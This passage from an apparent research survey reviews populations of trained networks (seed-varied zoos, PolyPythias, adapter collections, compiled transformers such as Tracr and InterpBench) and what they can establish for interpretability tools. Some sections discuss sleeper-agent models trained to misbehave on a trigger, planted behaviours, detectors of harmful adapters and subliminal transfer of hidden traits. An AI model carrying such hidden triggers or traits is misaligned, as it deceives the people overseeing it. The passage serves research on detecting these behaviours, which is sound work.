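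Zoos that vary only the seed can also make predictors look better than they are. On MNIST, summary statistics explained 98.7 percent of the variation in accuracy in the seed-only zoo. But the accuracy of the fully trained networks in that zoo has a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points. Most of the variation must come from states saved at different stages of training, so a predictor can score well by estimating how long a network has trained. Summary statistics predicted the training epoch almost as well, with an R² of 0.98. A high score for predicting accuracy in this zoo is therefore poor evidence that a predictor can tell two fully trained networks apart.

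A large distance between two networks' weights is also poor evidence that the networks really differ. *Hyper-Representations* reordered the hidden units of a network before training, then trained both versions on the same data. The two had the same accuracy at every epoch but stayed far apart in weight space throughout training.

### Unfamiliar datasets and architectures

*Hyper-Representations* tested whether a predictor trained on one zoo also works on others. It used the four zoos of Unterthiner and colleagues, which share an architecture but use different image datasets. The task was to rank networks by generalisation gap, the difference between accuracy on training data and on new data. The score was Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

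Predictors averaged 0.43 on new networks from their own zoo and 0.13 across the twelve pairings of different zoos. Similarity of subject matter does not easily explain the pattern. A predictor trained on the handwritten-digit zoo scored 0.23 on networks that read house numbers, but the reverse transfer scored −0.04. The best transfer, 0.39, was from networks that classify colour photographs of animals and vehicles to networks that classify clothing. *Hyper-Representations* says the predictors recover the order of networks to a significant degree, which seems too strong a claim for an average of 0.13.

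The 2026 survey by Han and colleagues reports that predictors that ignore the symmetries of weights often fail on architectures they were not trained on, though it gives no figures. It also reports that nobody has yet built a predictor that works across very different kinds of network. Eilertsen and colleagues partly avoided this problem with classifiers that read only 5,000 weights at a time and so accept a network of any shape. But their test networks came from the same set of small architectures as their training networks.

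### Choosing settings by the kind of network they produce

Varying the settings widely doesn't guarantee an interesting variety of networks. Schürholt and colleagues measured how often two networks in a zoo give the same answer. In the zoos with varied settings, agreement clustered near 10 percent and 90 percent. Most of the datasets have ten classes, so guessing would produce about 10 percent agreement. Much of the diversity in these zoos therefore probably comes from including networks that learned almost nothing alongside others that learned much the same thing as each other.

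In a toy zoo from *Hyper-Representations*, about 700 of 3,600 planned runs crashed, and Eilertsen and colleagues set aside about 2,500 of their 13,000 networks when they analysed accuracy. If failures are more common with one activation function or learning rate, discarding them leaves an unbalanced grid, in which settings that the builder varied independently become correlated.

Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, instead chose settings to cover five training regimes, which they call phases. Their collection has 12 zoos and about 2,500 networks, each with between 11,000 and 900 million parameters. Ten zoos contain image classifiers, one contains 264 GPT-2-type language models, and one contains 420 networks that solve an equation from physics.

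The populations vary in load and temperature. Load is the amount of data relative to the network's capacity, and in the image and language zoos, wider networks lower it. Temperature is the noisiness of the training steps, and smaller batches or a higher learning rate raise it. Each combination of load and temperature has three models, trained with different seeds.

The phases describe the loss landscape, in which each possible set of weights has a height equal to the network's error. One of the measurements, mode connectivity, asks whether a low path joins two trained networks:

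mc = ½(L(θ) + L(θ′)) − L(γ(t*))

Here θ and θ′ are the weights of the two networks, L is the loss, γ is a curve fitted between θ and θ′, and t* is the point on the curve where the loss differs most from the average loss of the two networks. Suppose both networks have a loss of 0.2, but the loss rises to 1.0 along the curve. Then mc = 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, and a barrier separates the networks. A positive value means that the curve passes through weights with a lower loss than either network, which is a sign of poor training.

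| Phase | Training loss | Landscape nearby | Connectivity | Similarity of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: underfitted and undersized | High | Rugged | Negative | Not used |
| II: underfitted | High | Rugged | Positive | Not used |
| III: undersized | Low | Smooth | Negative | Not used |
| IV-A: generalising | Low | Smooth | Near zero | High |
| IV-B: overfitted | Low | Smooth | Near zero | Low |

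Connectivity and similarity both compare two networks, so a phase is a property of a setting and can't be identified from one seed per setting. Three seeds give only three pairs, and any two of those pairs share a network, so estimates near the border between two phases must be rough.

A network's phase affects how well some methods work on it. Well-trained networks from phase IV often kept their accuracy better after pruning, the removal of many weights. Averaging the weights from different epochs helped mainly in the noisy regions of phases I and II, and did little in phase IV. An interpretability tool might also work better in some phases than in others, and testing it only on well-trained networks would then overstate how widely it works. Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues tried methods such as pruning, fine-tuning and averaging, but did not examine whether networks in different phases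 rely on different mechanisms.

In most of the zoos, load depends on width, so phase is confounded with network size. A meta-model trained on these zoos could predict phase fairly well just by detecting width. Varying load through the amount of data in half of the networks would break this correlation.

### Language models that differ in seed

Training a language model from scratch costs far more, so these populations are smaller and usually vary only the seed. Their forerunner was the MultiBERTs of Sellam and colleagues, a set of 25 training runs of BERT at one size. BERT is an encoder, which reads a whole passage at once, unlike the decoders behind chatbots, which predict text from left to right.

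van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, built a comparable resource for decoders. They added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the five original runs, this makes ten seeds per size. Every run took 143,000 training steps on the same 300-billion-token collection of English text, and each has 154 checkpoints.

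Models trained from different seeds had similar average performance but often gave different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's multiple-choice answers with those of the original seed using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If a question has four equally popular answers, two models with this κ choose the same one about five times in eight. An explanation of why one model gave a particular answer may therefore not apply to a model trained from another seed, because that model may have answered differently.

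Agreement was higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000, when the models could do very little. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models from all the seeds were giving the same wrong answers at that stage. Measures of gender bias varied widely between seeds, which they attribute to unreliable benchmarks rather than to differences between the models.

Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, had sudden jumps in training loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights at every checkpoint and fitted a statistical model that sorts checkpoints into five recurring states. The eight normal runs at this size passed through the states in order, while the two outliers skipped one long before their accuracy fell. This is of limited use as an early warning, because predicting final performance reliably required at least 120,000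 of the 143,000 training steps.

Two bad runs in ten also give a very imprecise estimate of the true rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 56 percent. If the true rate is 20 percent, a researcher who trains three seeds has about an even chance of seeing no bad runs.

### Starting weights and data order

In PolyPythias, as in the MultiBERTs, a new seed changes both the starting weights and the data order. In PolyPythias it changes slightly more than the order, because the training software shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences. Each seed therefore produces sequences that no other seed produces.

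To see why this matters, write a model's score as

score = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ

where μ is the average, aᵢ is the effect of starting weights i, bⱼ is the effect of data order j, and cᵢⱼ is whatever is peculiar to that combination. When every run has new starting weights and a new order, the variance between runs is the sum of the variances of a, b and c. Training more seeds measures this sum more precisely but never divides it up.

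Training models on every combination of several starting weights and several data orders makes it possible to separate the effects of the two factors. Nine runs could combine three sets of starting weights with three data orders, using the same compute as the nine new seeds that PolyPythias has at each model size. If scores differ between starting weights but hardly at all between data orders, the starting weights are responsible. Three levels of each factor would give only rough estimates, and a single run per combination can't separate a true interaction between the factors from noise in the computation.

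In the data-order experiments on planted behaviours by Szablewski and colleagues, all the models come from one parent, so their starting weights are the same. But these experiments cover only a short period of fine-tuning, so they can't show how much data order matters over a whole pretraining run. In the results that follow, "across seeds" means that the starting weights and the data order both changed or may have changed.

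### Which findings recur

To check whether a component recurs in another model, a researcher first needs a way to find its counterpart there. For neurons, the usual method is to run the same text through both models and look for pairs whose activations rise and fall together. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares attention heads by their attention scores, which record how strongly each token attends to every other token. For a given text, these scores form matrices with the same rows and columns in every model, so a researcher can compare them directly across seeds.

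Most neurons do not recur across seeds. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models with different seeds, over 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons were universal, meaning they consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. Unusually for neurons, most of these had a clear interpretation, and some had recognisable functions, such as switching off an attention head or changing the model's confidence in its next-token prediction.

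Researchers who study one model and pick its clearest neurons as examples may be picking the ones most likely to recur in other models, and these examples will make the rest of the network look more universal than it is.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tracked universal neurons in five models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. Most stayed universal, particularly in deeper layers, and disabling them noticeably changed the models' predictions. The low percentage of universal neurons applies only to neurons compared one at a time. Two models could hold the same information in different combinations of neurons, which a search for matching pairs would miss.

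Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven properties of language, including parts of speech, names and sentiment. The probes' scores followed similar curves across seeds, rising rapidly between training steps 1,000 and 10,000. The curves were also similar across model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99. That correlation is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because any two curves that rise early and then flatten will correlate strongly.

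Van der Wal and colleagues trained new probes for each model, so their stable probe results show that the information is available in every seed. A probe trained on one seed might still not work on another, because the same information may lie in a different direction.

The evidence on circuits is similarly mixed. Trott's previous-token heads emerged at a consistent point in training, but their layer varied, and the GPT-2 models of He and colleagues differed in how many heads they needed. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports similar development in two Pythia models, one with 14 million parameters and one with 410 million. In both, attention heads that may help disambiguate words emerged along with the ability to do so. Its follow-up design covers nine seeds of the smaller model at all 154 checkpoints.

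These results use different measures, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. But they suggest that claims about what a model can represent, and when it learns to, are safer to generalise than claims about which neuron or head is responsible.

### How much a set of seeds can establish

One failure shows that a finding does not hold for every run of a recipe, but it takes many successful runs to show that exceptions are rare. If a circuit appears in all ten seeds, it could still be missing from as many as 26 percent of runs, at 95 percent confidence, because 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. With 25 seeds, as in the MultiBERTs, this upper limit falls to 11 percent, and with the 1,000 seeds of an image zoo it falls to 0.3 percent.

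All of these limits apply only to further runs of the same recipe. At each model size, the ten PolyPythias seeds share their architecture, training corpus, learning-rate schedule and code. If a quirk of the corpus produces a feature, that feature will recur in every seed, and a researcher could easily mistake it for something that language models learn in general.

The five sizes help a little, since a finding that holds from 14 to 410 million parameters is less likely to be an artifact of one architecture. But the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and only the 410-million-parameter runs produced outliers, so extrapolating upwards from the smaller sizes is risky.

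Builders have to vary the training recipe to test whether a mechanism depends on it. The survey by Han and colleagues describes a vision-transformer zoo that varies the training objective. Seven of its pretraining runs learned from labelled images, and three learned by comparing images without labels. Ten runs are too few to train a meta-model, so the zoo's builders fine-tuned each pretrained network under 24 different settings. This produced 240 networks, in groups of 24 that share the same pretraining run.

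## Partial retraining and shared frozen backbones

A builder who fine-tunes can keep part of a network fixed and retrain the rest. How much they retrain determines which causes of difference between models researchers can identify from the population.

| What the builder retrains | What the population isolates | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| A new output layer | How a task uses existing features | Any change in the features |
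| Some layers, after resetting them | What those layers contribute | Changes that would have spread to other layers |
| An adapter on a frozen backbone | Fine-tuning data and settings, within a low-rank change | Pretraining, and changes that need a higher rank |
| All weights, from a common checkpoint | The whole effect of fine-tuning | Pretraining |

All four designs hide the effect of pretraining unless the builder repeats them on several backbones.

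### From the output layer to a few inner layers

When a builder trains 100 new output layers on one frozen image classifier, all 100 models turn a given picture into the same features. The models can differ only in how they weigh those features, so they are no use for studying how networks form them. Even the seed hardly matters, because with fixed features and a little weight decay, the usual classification loss has a single minimum, which every seed approaches if training lasts long enough.

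Researchers reset inner layers to find where a network stores a property. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) describes the simplest version, which returns one layer to its initial weights, leaves the others as trained, and measures the loss of accuracy without retraining. If accuracy barely drops, the layer is "ambient"; otherwise it is "critical". But a layer can be critical without storing the property. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reports that the layers needed to reproduce mislabelled training examples were also the ones needed for ordinary examples.

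The same study therefore also reset one layer, froze the rest, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled examples only. The network still reproduced many of the wrong labels, although the new layer was never trained on them, so the other layers must have held the information.

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) used a similar method on networks that had forgotten one image task after learning a second. It froze the early layers as they were after the second task, returned the later layers to their earlier state, and retrained those later layers on the first task. Retraining only the last couple of layers nearly restored the old performance, so the early layers had lost little that the first task needed. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (2021) found that pretraining had harmed its networks and that resetting the last four or five of their six modules undid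 the harm.

Recovery after retraining shows that the frozen layers contain enough information, but the original network may not have used it. Probes have the same weakness. Where the builder splits the network can also affect the result. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) copied pretrained weights into only some layers of each network, fine-tuned the network, and then reset one layer at a time. In vision transformers, the critical layers often lay at the boundary the researchers had chosen between copied and uncopied layers.

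Nobody seems to have published a population built around partial retraining. One would be useful because it could provide labels for where a property is located, which are otherwise hard to get. If a builder resets one block of layers and retrains it once with a planted property and once without, the two models differ only in that block. A tool that points to another block is wrong about where the difference originates. With five parent networks, four blocks, two datasets (planted and clean) and three seeds, the population would have 120 models. It needs several parents because a single parent would show only where that network can hold the property. The builder would also have to match expression rates across blocks, because otherwise a block that learned the property weakly would look like a block that the tool works poorly on.

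### Adapters and comparable weights

Adapters take few enough resources to train that very large populations are practical. *Adapters as Data* (2026) uses about 65,000 of them, each trained to make the same frozen image generator produce one synthetic face. *W2T* (2026) includes 10,000 adapters for the language model Llama-3.2-3B, all trained on one question-answering task under randomised settings.

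When two adapters share a backbone, W₁ = W₀ + B₁A₁ and W₂ = W₀ + B₂A₂, so

W₁ − W₂ = B₁A₁ − B₂A₂

Subtracting the weights of two models that share a frozen backbone cancels the backbone. Both models also inherit its order of units, so researchers can compare the products BA row by row. They can't compare the factors B and A this way, because (BC)(C⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible r × r matrix C.

Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, measured how much of this comparability remains when the backbone changes. They used 168 adapters, from three runs for each combination of eight image-classification tasks and seven backbones with the same architecture but different pretraining. They concatenated all the weight changes BA in an adapter into one vector and computed the cosine between vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

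| Backbone | Task | Average cosine between separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0.424 |
| Same | Different | 0.014 |
| Different | Same | 0.0002 |

The arbitrary order and signs of coordinates within an attention head can explain the last row. If training changes coordinate 3 in one backbone and the equivalent coordinate 40 in another, the two changes add nothing to the cosine. Kawamoto and colleagues prove that if orders and signs are random and independent across backbones, the expected cosine is zero. For networks like theirs, with 288 blocks of 64 rows each and equal changes in every block, the cosine's typical size is at most 1/√(288 × 64), or about 0.007. They assume this randomness, but the measured cosines roughly fit the prediction.

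The mismatch affects behaviour too. In *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) summed the adapters that seven backbones had learned for the same task and applied the sum to each backbone. Accuracy rose by 30.21 percentage points on average, but by only 0.06 points when they left out the target backbone's own adapter. A tool trained on one backbone learns which directions in that backbone's weights matter, and we have no reason to expect the same directions to matter in another.

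When the mix of backbones differs between planted and clean adapters, the backbone is a confound that a detector can easily exploit. Kawamoto and colleagues identified an adapter's backbone from the sizes of its updates alone in all 168 cases when they had reference adapters for the same task. With reference adapters from other tasks, their accuracy fell to 26 percent, compared with 14 percent for guessing.

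### Full fine-tuning from a common checkpoint

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but a common ancestor still makes models easier to compare, even at the level of sparse autoencoder features. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a parent model, then continued training it on a descendant fine-tuned as a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave when a certain tag appears. Each feature kept its index in the autoencoder's dictionary, so they could see how far it had shifted.

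The dictionary changes with both the model and the text, so the researchers used all four combinations of model (parent or sleeper agent) and text (ordinary or sleeper-agent). An automated judge linked 12 percent of the 169 entries that shifted most on both counts to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 percent of randomly chosen entries. But in a control that replaced the sleeper agent with a model that had only been pretrained, the judge linked 17 percent. Much of the apparent signal therefore came from the text. The control's entries mostly responded to single words, and steering with them did not produce the behaviour, so the researchers needed steering to distinguish the sleeper agent from the control. The method works only for two checkpoints of the same model.

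A builder can study pretraining and fine-tuning together by fine-tuning several pretrained models with the same set of configurations. Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* to produce the 240 networks that Han and colleagues describe. They started with ten pretrained models, seven trained with labels and three without, and fine-tuned each with every combination of two optimisers, three learning rates, two kinds of output layer and two seeds for that layer.

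The families are easy to see in the weights. Fine-tuned models lie 325 units from their own parent on average, while the parents lie 2,753 units apart. Distance from the parent is a poor measure of how much a model has learned, because it depends heavily on the optimiser. It averages 448 units with AdamW and 3.2 with plain gradient descent (SGD), yet at the highest learning rate, models with label-trained parents reached about 80 percent accuracy with AdamW and 76 percent with SGD.

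These averages cover only models above 65 percent accuracy. That cutoff removes every SGD model whose parent learned without labels, since the best of them reached 60.7 percent. The average distance of 501 for models with label-free parents therefore comes from AdamW models alone, while the 277 for models with label-trained parents includes SGD models that hardly moved. Most of this gap comes from the cutoff, since the reported averages imply a distance of roughly 425 for the AdamW models with label-trained parents. Falk and colleagues instead take the gap as a sign that pretraining with labels suits fine-tuning better.

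The zoo's ten pretraining runs use only six different seeds. The runs without labels all used smaller batches than the others, so objective and batch size vary together.

### Can one recover a family tree from weights?

Falk and colleagues used their zoo to test a lineage-prediction method, which uses only the weights to predict which model descends from which. The method first groups models by distance, then links close neighbours within each group. It determines which of two linked models came first using kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values the weights contain. Each test had ten parents with twelve descendants each, giving 120 true links.

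When the descendants were successive checkpoints of one fine-tuning run, the reported scores correspond to 98 correct links out of 120. When they differed in seed, learning rate or type of output layer, the method found 11, 10 and 9 links respectively. When they differed in optimiser, it found none.

Its accuracy was still at least 98.5 percent in every test. Almost all of the 16,900 possible links among 130 models are absent, so predicting no links would be 99.3 percent accurate, a score the method beat only in the checkpoint test.

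The zoo also shows that separately pretrained transformers are hard to align. Averaging the weights of models that differ only in fine-tuning seed sometimes improved accuracy. Averaging across the ten pretraining runs, after an algorithm reordered the units to match, never gave more than 1 percent accuracy on a task with 100 classes, which is no better than guessing. Averaging ten networks at once is a difficult test, but reordering alone was clearly not enough to make it work.

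### Reading weights within a family and across families

Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, call a family a model tree. In a preliminary experiment, they trained two populations of 500 small image classifiers, each classifier on 25 classes drawn from the same 50. The classifiers in one population all started from the same network, which had been trained for one epoch on other classes, while those in the other each started from a different random initialization. A linear meta-model then predicted from the weights which classes each classifier had learned. Its accuracy was 84.4 percent with the shared start and 50.2 percent with separate starts, where guessing gives 50 percent.

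Only the first population had any pretraining, so the two differ in more than sharing. Horwitz and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, which used four families, each with its own briefly pretrained parent, and tested only on the first family. With 350 training models from that family, accuracy was 84.4 percent. Adding models from a second family to the training set lowered accuracy to 75.2 percent, and with all four families it was 72.4 percent.

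Their main population has 14,000 models in five separate trees. Four trees contain 1,000 image classifiers each, and each classifier was fully fine-tuned on 50 of 100 classes with randomly chosen settings. The fifth has 10,000 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, each trained on five to ten pictures of one kind of object.

Their weight-reading method, ProbeX, takes a single weight matrix X from a model and computes

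y = T Σₗ Mₗ σ(VᵀXᵀuₗ)

ProbeX multiplies the matrix by 128 probe vectors uₗ, which it learns rather than takes from a dataset. A shared matrix V shortens each resulting vector, σ sets negative numbers to zero, and a small matrix Mₗ, different for each probe, encodes the result. ProbeX adds up the encodings, and T turns the sum into a prediction, such as one score for each of the 100 classes. For this task, with a 768 × 768 matrix, ProbeX needs 2.3 million weights, while a plain linear classifier would need about 59 million. Horwitz and colleagues train ProbeX on each layer separately and keep the layer that does best on validation models.

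| Tree | Summary statistics | Linear classifier on raw weights | ProbeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 63.1% | 71.3% | 84.2% |
| Vision transformer, DINO pretraining | 51.1% | 61.4% | 70.5% |
| Vision transformer, MAE pretraining | 50.2% | 66.6% | 76.5% |
| Vision transformer, pretraining with labels | 52.2% | 66.3% | 88.5% |

Random guessing is again 50 percent accurate. Summary statistics predicted model accuracy well in the zoos trained from scratch, but they give almost no information about which classes a vision transformer was trained on.

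In the Stable Diffusion tree, ProbeX learned to match weights with text descriptions. It then identified the subjects of adapters trained on object categories absent from its own training data, with 89.8 percent accuracy among 30 candidates and 50.5 percent among 150. A method can therefore generalise to new properties while still being limited to one backbone.

ProbeX handles several trees by sorting models into trees by distance, which worked perfectly, and then using a separately trained copy for each tree. It can't be used on a model from a new tree until someone trains another copy. This may be tolerable for finding models in public collections, since 20 trees covered half of the models in Horwitz and colleagues' analysis of roughly 250,000 Hugging Face models with a recorded parent. It is a more serious limitation for auditors, who would need a labelled population for every new base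 model.

### Splitting the data by family

To claim that a tool works on new families, researchers have to hold out each family in turn. They can run ten such tests with the vision-transformer zoo and seven with the 168 adapters of Kawamoto and colleagues. Because the adapters' tasks and backbones are crossed, researchers can also hold out a task and a backbone together.

Restricting a study to one family doesn't remove the other confounds. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) built 38 adapters on one Llama model and trained classifiers on features of their weights. One classifier separated healthy adapters from harmful ones perfectly. But the healthy adapters had learned to imitate good answers, while the harmful ones in the classifier's training data had learned from answer pairs with reversed preferences. The classifier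 may therefore have detected the training method rather than harmfulness.

A comparison between two reversed-preference groups, one trained against harmlessness and the other against helpfulness, avoids this problem and was also perfect, but the test set had only five adapters. Adapters within a group also shared a seed and differed mainly in the number of training steps, so they were nearly checkpoints of one run.

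Paul then tried the classifier on adapters made by writing a steering vector directly into the weights. It rated all of them less harmful than every reversed-preference adapter. This is an extreme test, since the steered models no longer produced coherent text, but it shows that a shared backbone did not make the classifier general.

### Traits that pass through shared starting weights

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher through data unrelated to the trait. For example, when a teacher that favours cats writes lists of numbers, a student trained on filtered versions of those lists comes to favour cats too. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, found that it largely disappeared when teacher and student had different base models.

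A simplified version of their theoretical argument shows why common starting weights could matter. Let both models start at the same weights, and let the teacher acquire its trait through a small change δ. Its output on an input x then changes by about J(x)δ, where J(x) records how sensitive the output is to each weight. If the student learns to match the teacher's outputs under squared error, its first step points in the direction

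Σₓ J(x)ᵀJ(x)δ

The inner product of this step with δ is Σₓ ‖J(x)δ‖², which can't be negative. So whatever the inputs are about, the step doesn't move the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it towards that change. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its outputs respond differently to changes in the weights.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this on the 160-million-parameter PolyPythias, varying starting weights and data order separately. They gave teacher models a favourite animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and compared these students with controls trained on numbers from models without the preference. The table shows how many students were more likely than any control to name the animal, and how large the rise was among those students.

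| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, but they help a lot in these models. The pattern does not hold in a second family, OLMo, where the median rise was 9.6 points within the same model, 2.1 when only the starting weights were shared, and 3.4 when only the pretraining corpus was shared. The size of the advantage is also uncertain because the many thousands of student runs come from a small number of pretrained models.

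In this experiment, Tang and colleagues found a mistake in PolyPythias, a published population. Some of its models are supposed to differ from the original only in starting weights, but at the first saved training step their weights exactly matched the original's starting weights, so the team had to train new ones. The team also retrained the original with the same seed and data order on different hardware. Traits passed between this copy and the original only about as strongly as between models with different data orders, so a recorded seed evidently does not guarantee the same model.

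Larger models show the same gap between families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the settings, while the Llama student did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes such gaps to model-specific parts of the trait's direction in activation space. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to adapters, but Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all the weights.

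The advantage of a shared starting point may depend on how much of the teacher's output the student sees. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full next-word probabilities, traits passed between different models, and identical models had no consistent advantage. However, those probabilities include the scores for animal names. In a variant that used only the teacher's top-ranked words, removing the animal names left almost no transfer from the 160-million-parameter model to a larger one.

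Builders often use a language model to write their training data, so subliminal learning can introduce a confound. If a version of the parent with the quirk writes the data for the planted models and people write the data for the clean ones, the planted models may pick up undocumented traits. Using the same writer for both datasets doesn't help if it has the quirk only when it writes for the planted models. Using a writer from another model family reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, as the Llama student's few percent shows.

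## Test suites whose right answer is known by construction

A circuit-finding tool returns a list of components, which researchers usually check against a circuit that others worked out by hand. These references are unreliable. The most studied one is GPT-2 small's circuit for the two-names task. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, replaced each component's activations with those from another input and found that some components outside this circuit affected the output more than some inside it. Tools can also return different circuits for the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models and found that circuits with different connections carried out the same computation. So when a tool's circuit differs from the reference, either may be wrong, or both may be right.

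Builders can avoid this problem by choosing the answer before they make the network. They can fix the whole mechanism, only the decision rule, or only the behaviour. So far, suites that fix more have used smaller networks. Those that fix the whole mechanism contain toy transformers, the one that fixes only the decision rule uses a 2-billion-parameter language model, and *AuditBench*, which fixes only the behaviour, uses a 70-billion-parameter one.

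### Compiled transformers

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose two kinds of operation match the two parts of a transformer layer. One kind changes the value at each position separately, as the layer's MLP does. The other selects certain positions and averages the values there, as an attention head does.

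Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "x a c x", it works like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| Is it an x? (computed by an MLP) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far (computed by an attention head) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Tracr turns the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates each operation into an MLP or attention head from a library of hand-built parts, assigns the parts to layers in a workable order, and writes out the weights. The network stores 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input, one records whether the token is an x, and one holds the fraction. If a tool reports that the attention head detects x's, the tool is wrong, because Tracr built an MLP to do that.

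Compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own directions in the activations, which no other variable uses. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a projection that compresses the activations into fewer dimensions. The x-counting network still worked with 6 numbers per position instead of 14. A compressed network that sorts numbers also reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It seems to encode each number's target position differently. The original program therefore no longer described the network exactly, which was the reason for compiling it.

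### Training a network to follow a circuit

The alternative is to train the network by gradient descent but reward it for following a chosen procedure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced this method as interchange intervention training. It swaps activations between inputs, as He and colleagues did to find circuits.

Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, illustrate the idea with the sum of three numbers, a + b + c. Suppose the builder wants the network to compute a + b first and then add c, and assigns a + b to one attention head. The builder runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces that head's activations with the ones it had on (4, 5, 7). If the head holds a + b, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds b + c instead, the output will be 1 + 12 = 13. Ordinary training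 can't distinguish these two networks, because both output 6 on (1, 2, 3) when no activations are replaced.

A network can pass this test and still compute something that isn't in the planned circuit. Suppose two spare heads both compute a, and the final layer adds one and subtracts the other. They cancel on every ordinary input, and also when the builder swaps the head that holds a + b. But if the builder swaps only the first spare head, the output changes from 6 to 6 + 4 − 1 = 9.

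Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for such effects and called the result strict interchange intervention training. Write N for the network, H for the chosen procedure, b for an input with correct answer y, and s for a second input. Let V be a part of the circuit and U a component outside it, and let "V ← s" mean that V takes its value from the run on s. With ℓ as the measure of error, training minimises

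w₁ ℓ(N(b), y) + w₂ ℓ(N(b; V ← s), H(b; V ← s)) + w₃ ℓ(N(b; U ← s), y)

The first term rewards right answers, the second makes the circuit's parts behave as planned, and the third keeps the spare components from affecting the output. The original method has no third term, and many spare components did affect the output in the networks that Gupta and colleagues trained without it.

The InterpBench suite contains 86 small transformers. One follows a simplified circuit for the two-names task, and 85 follow RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench, which has 121 programs according to Sun and Toneva. The published tool comparisons use only the first 16 of the program-based networks.

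### How well is the answer known?

In these 16 networks, swapping any single spare component changed at most 9 percent of answers, and usually none. Gupta and colleagues also ran a harder test, replacing all the spare components at once with their average activations. Accuracy then ranged from 63 to 100 percent on the classification tasks. On the x-counting task, where an answer counts as correct if it is within 0.05 of the right fraction, accuracy fell to zero. Even with a tolerance of 0.25, which is generous for a fraction between 0 and 1, it was only 84 percent.

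Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the unusual activations that such a large change produces, and natural networks have the same problem. But training swapped one spare component at a time, so another possible explanation is that two of them learned to cover for each other. Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspected this and changed the procedure so that each spare component has a 50 percent chance of being swapped at every step. Gupta and colleagues adopted the change for the 69 networks they added later, but the 16 in their tool comparison predate it.

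Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the early tasks and concluded that some don't work as intended and others require only memorisation. They considered five tasks the most robust, but two of those five had the lowest accuracy in the test that removes all spare components. Many of the later tasks apply a function such as the sine, cosine or square to each number in a list. A compiled network can do all of these with a lookup table, so the 86 networks probably contain far fewer than 86 kinds of mechanism.

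### How circuit-finding tools scored

Gupta and colleagues compared five tools. ACDC works backwards through the network and cuts each connection whose removal makes little difference. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that switches off as many components as possible while preserving the output, and a second version masks connections instead. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate every connection's importance at once. EAP with integrated gradients averages gradients over several points, which makes the estimate less erratic.

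For each network, a tool's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. The table compares ACDC's scores with those of the other four tools.

| Compared with ACDC | Chance that a random ACDC score is higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 56% | 0.10 |
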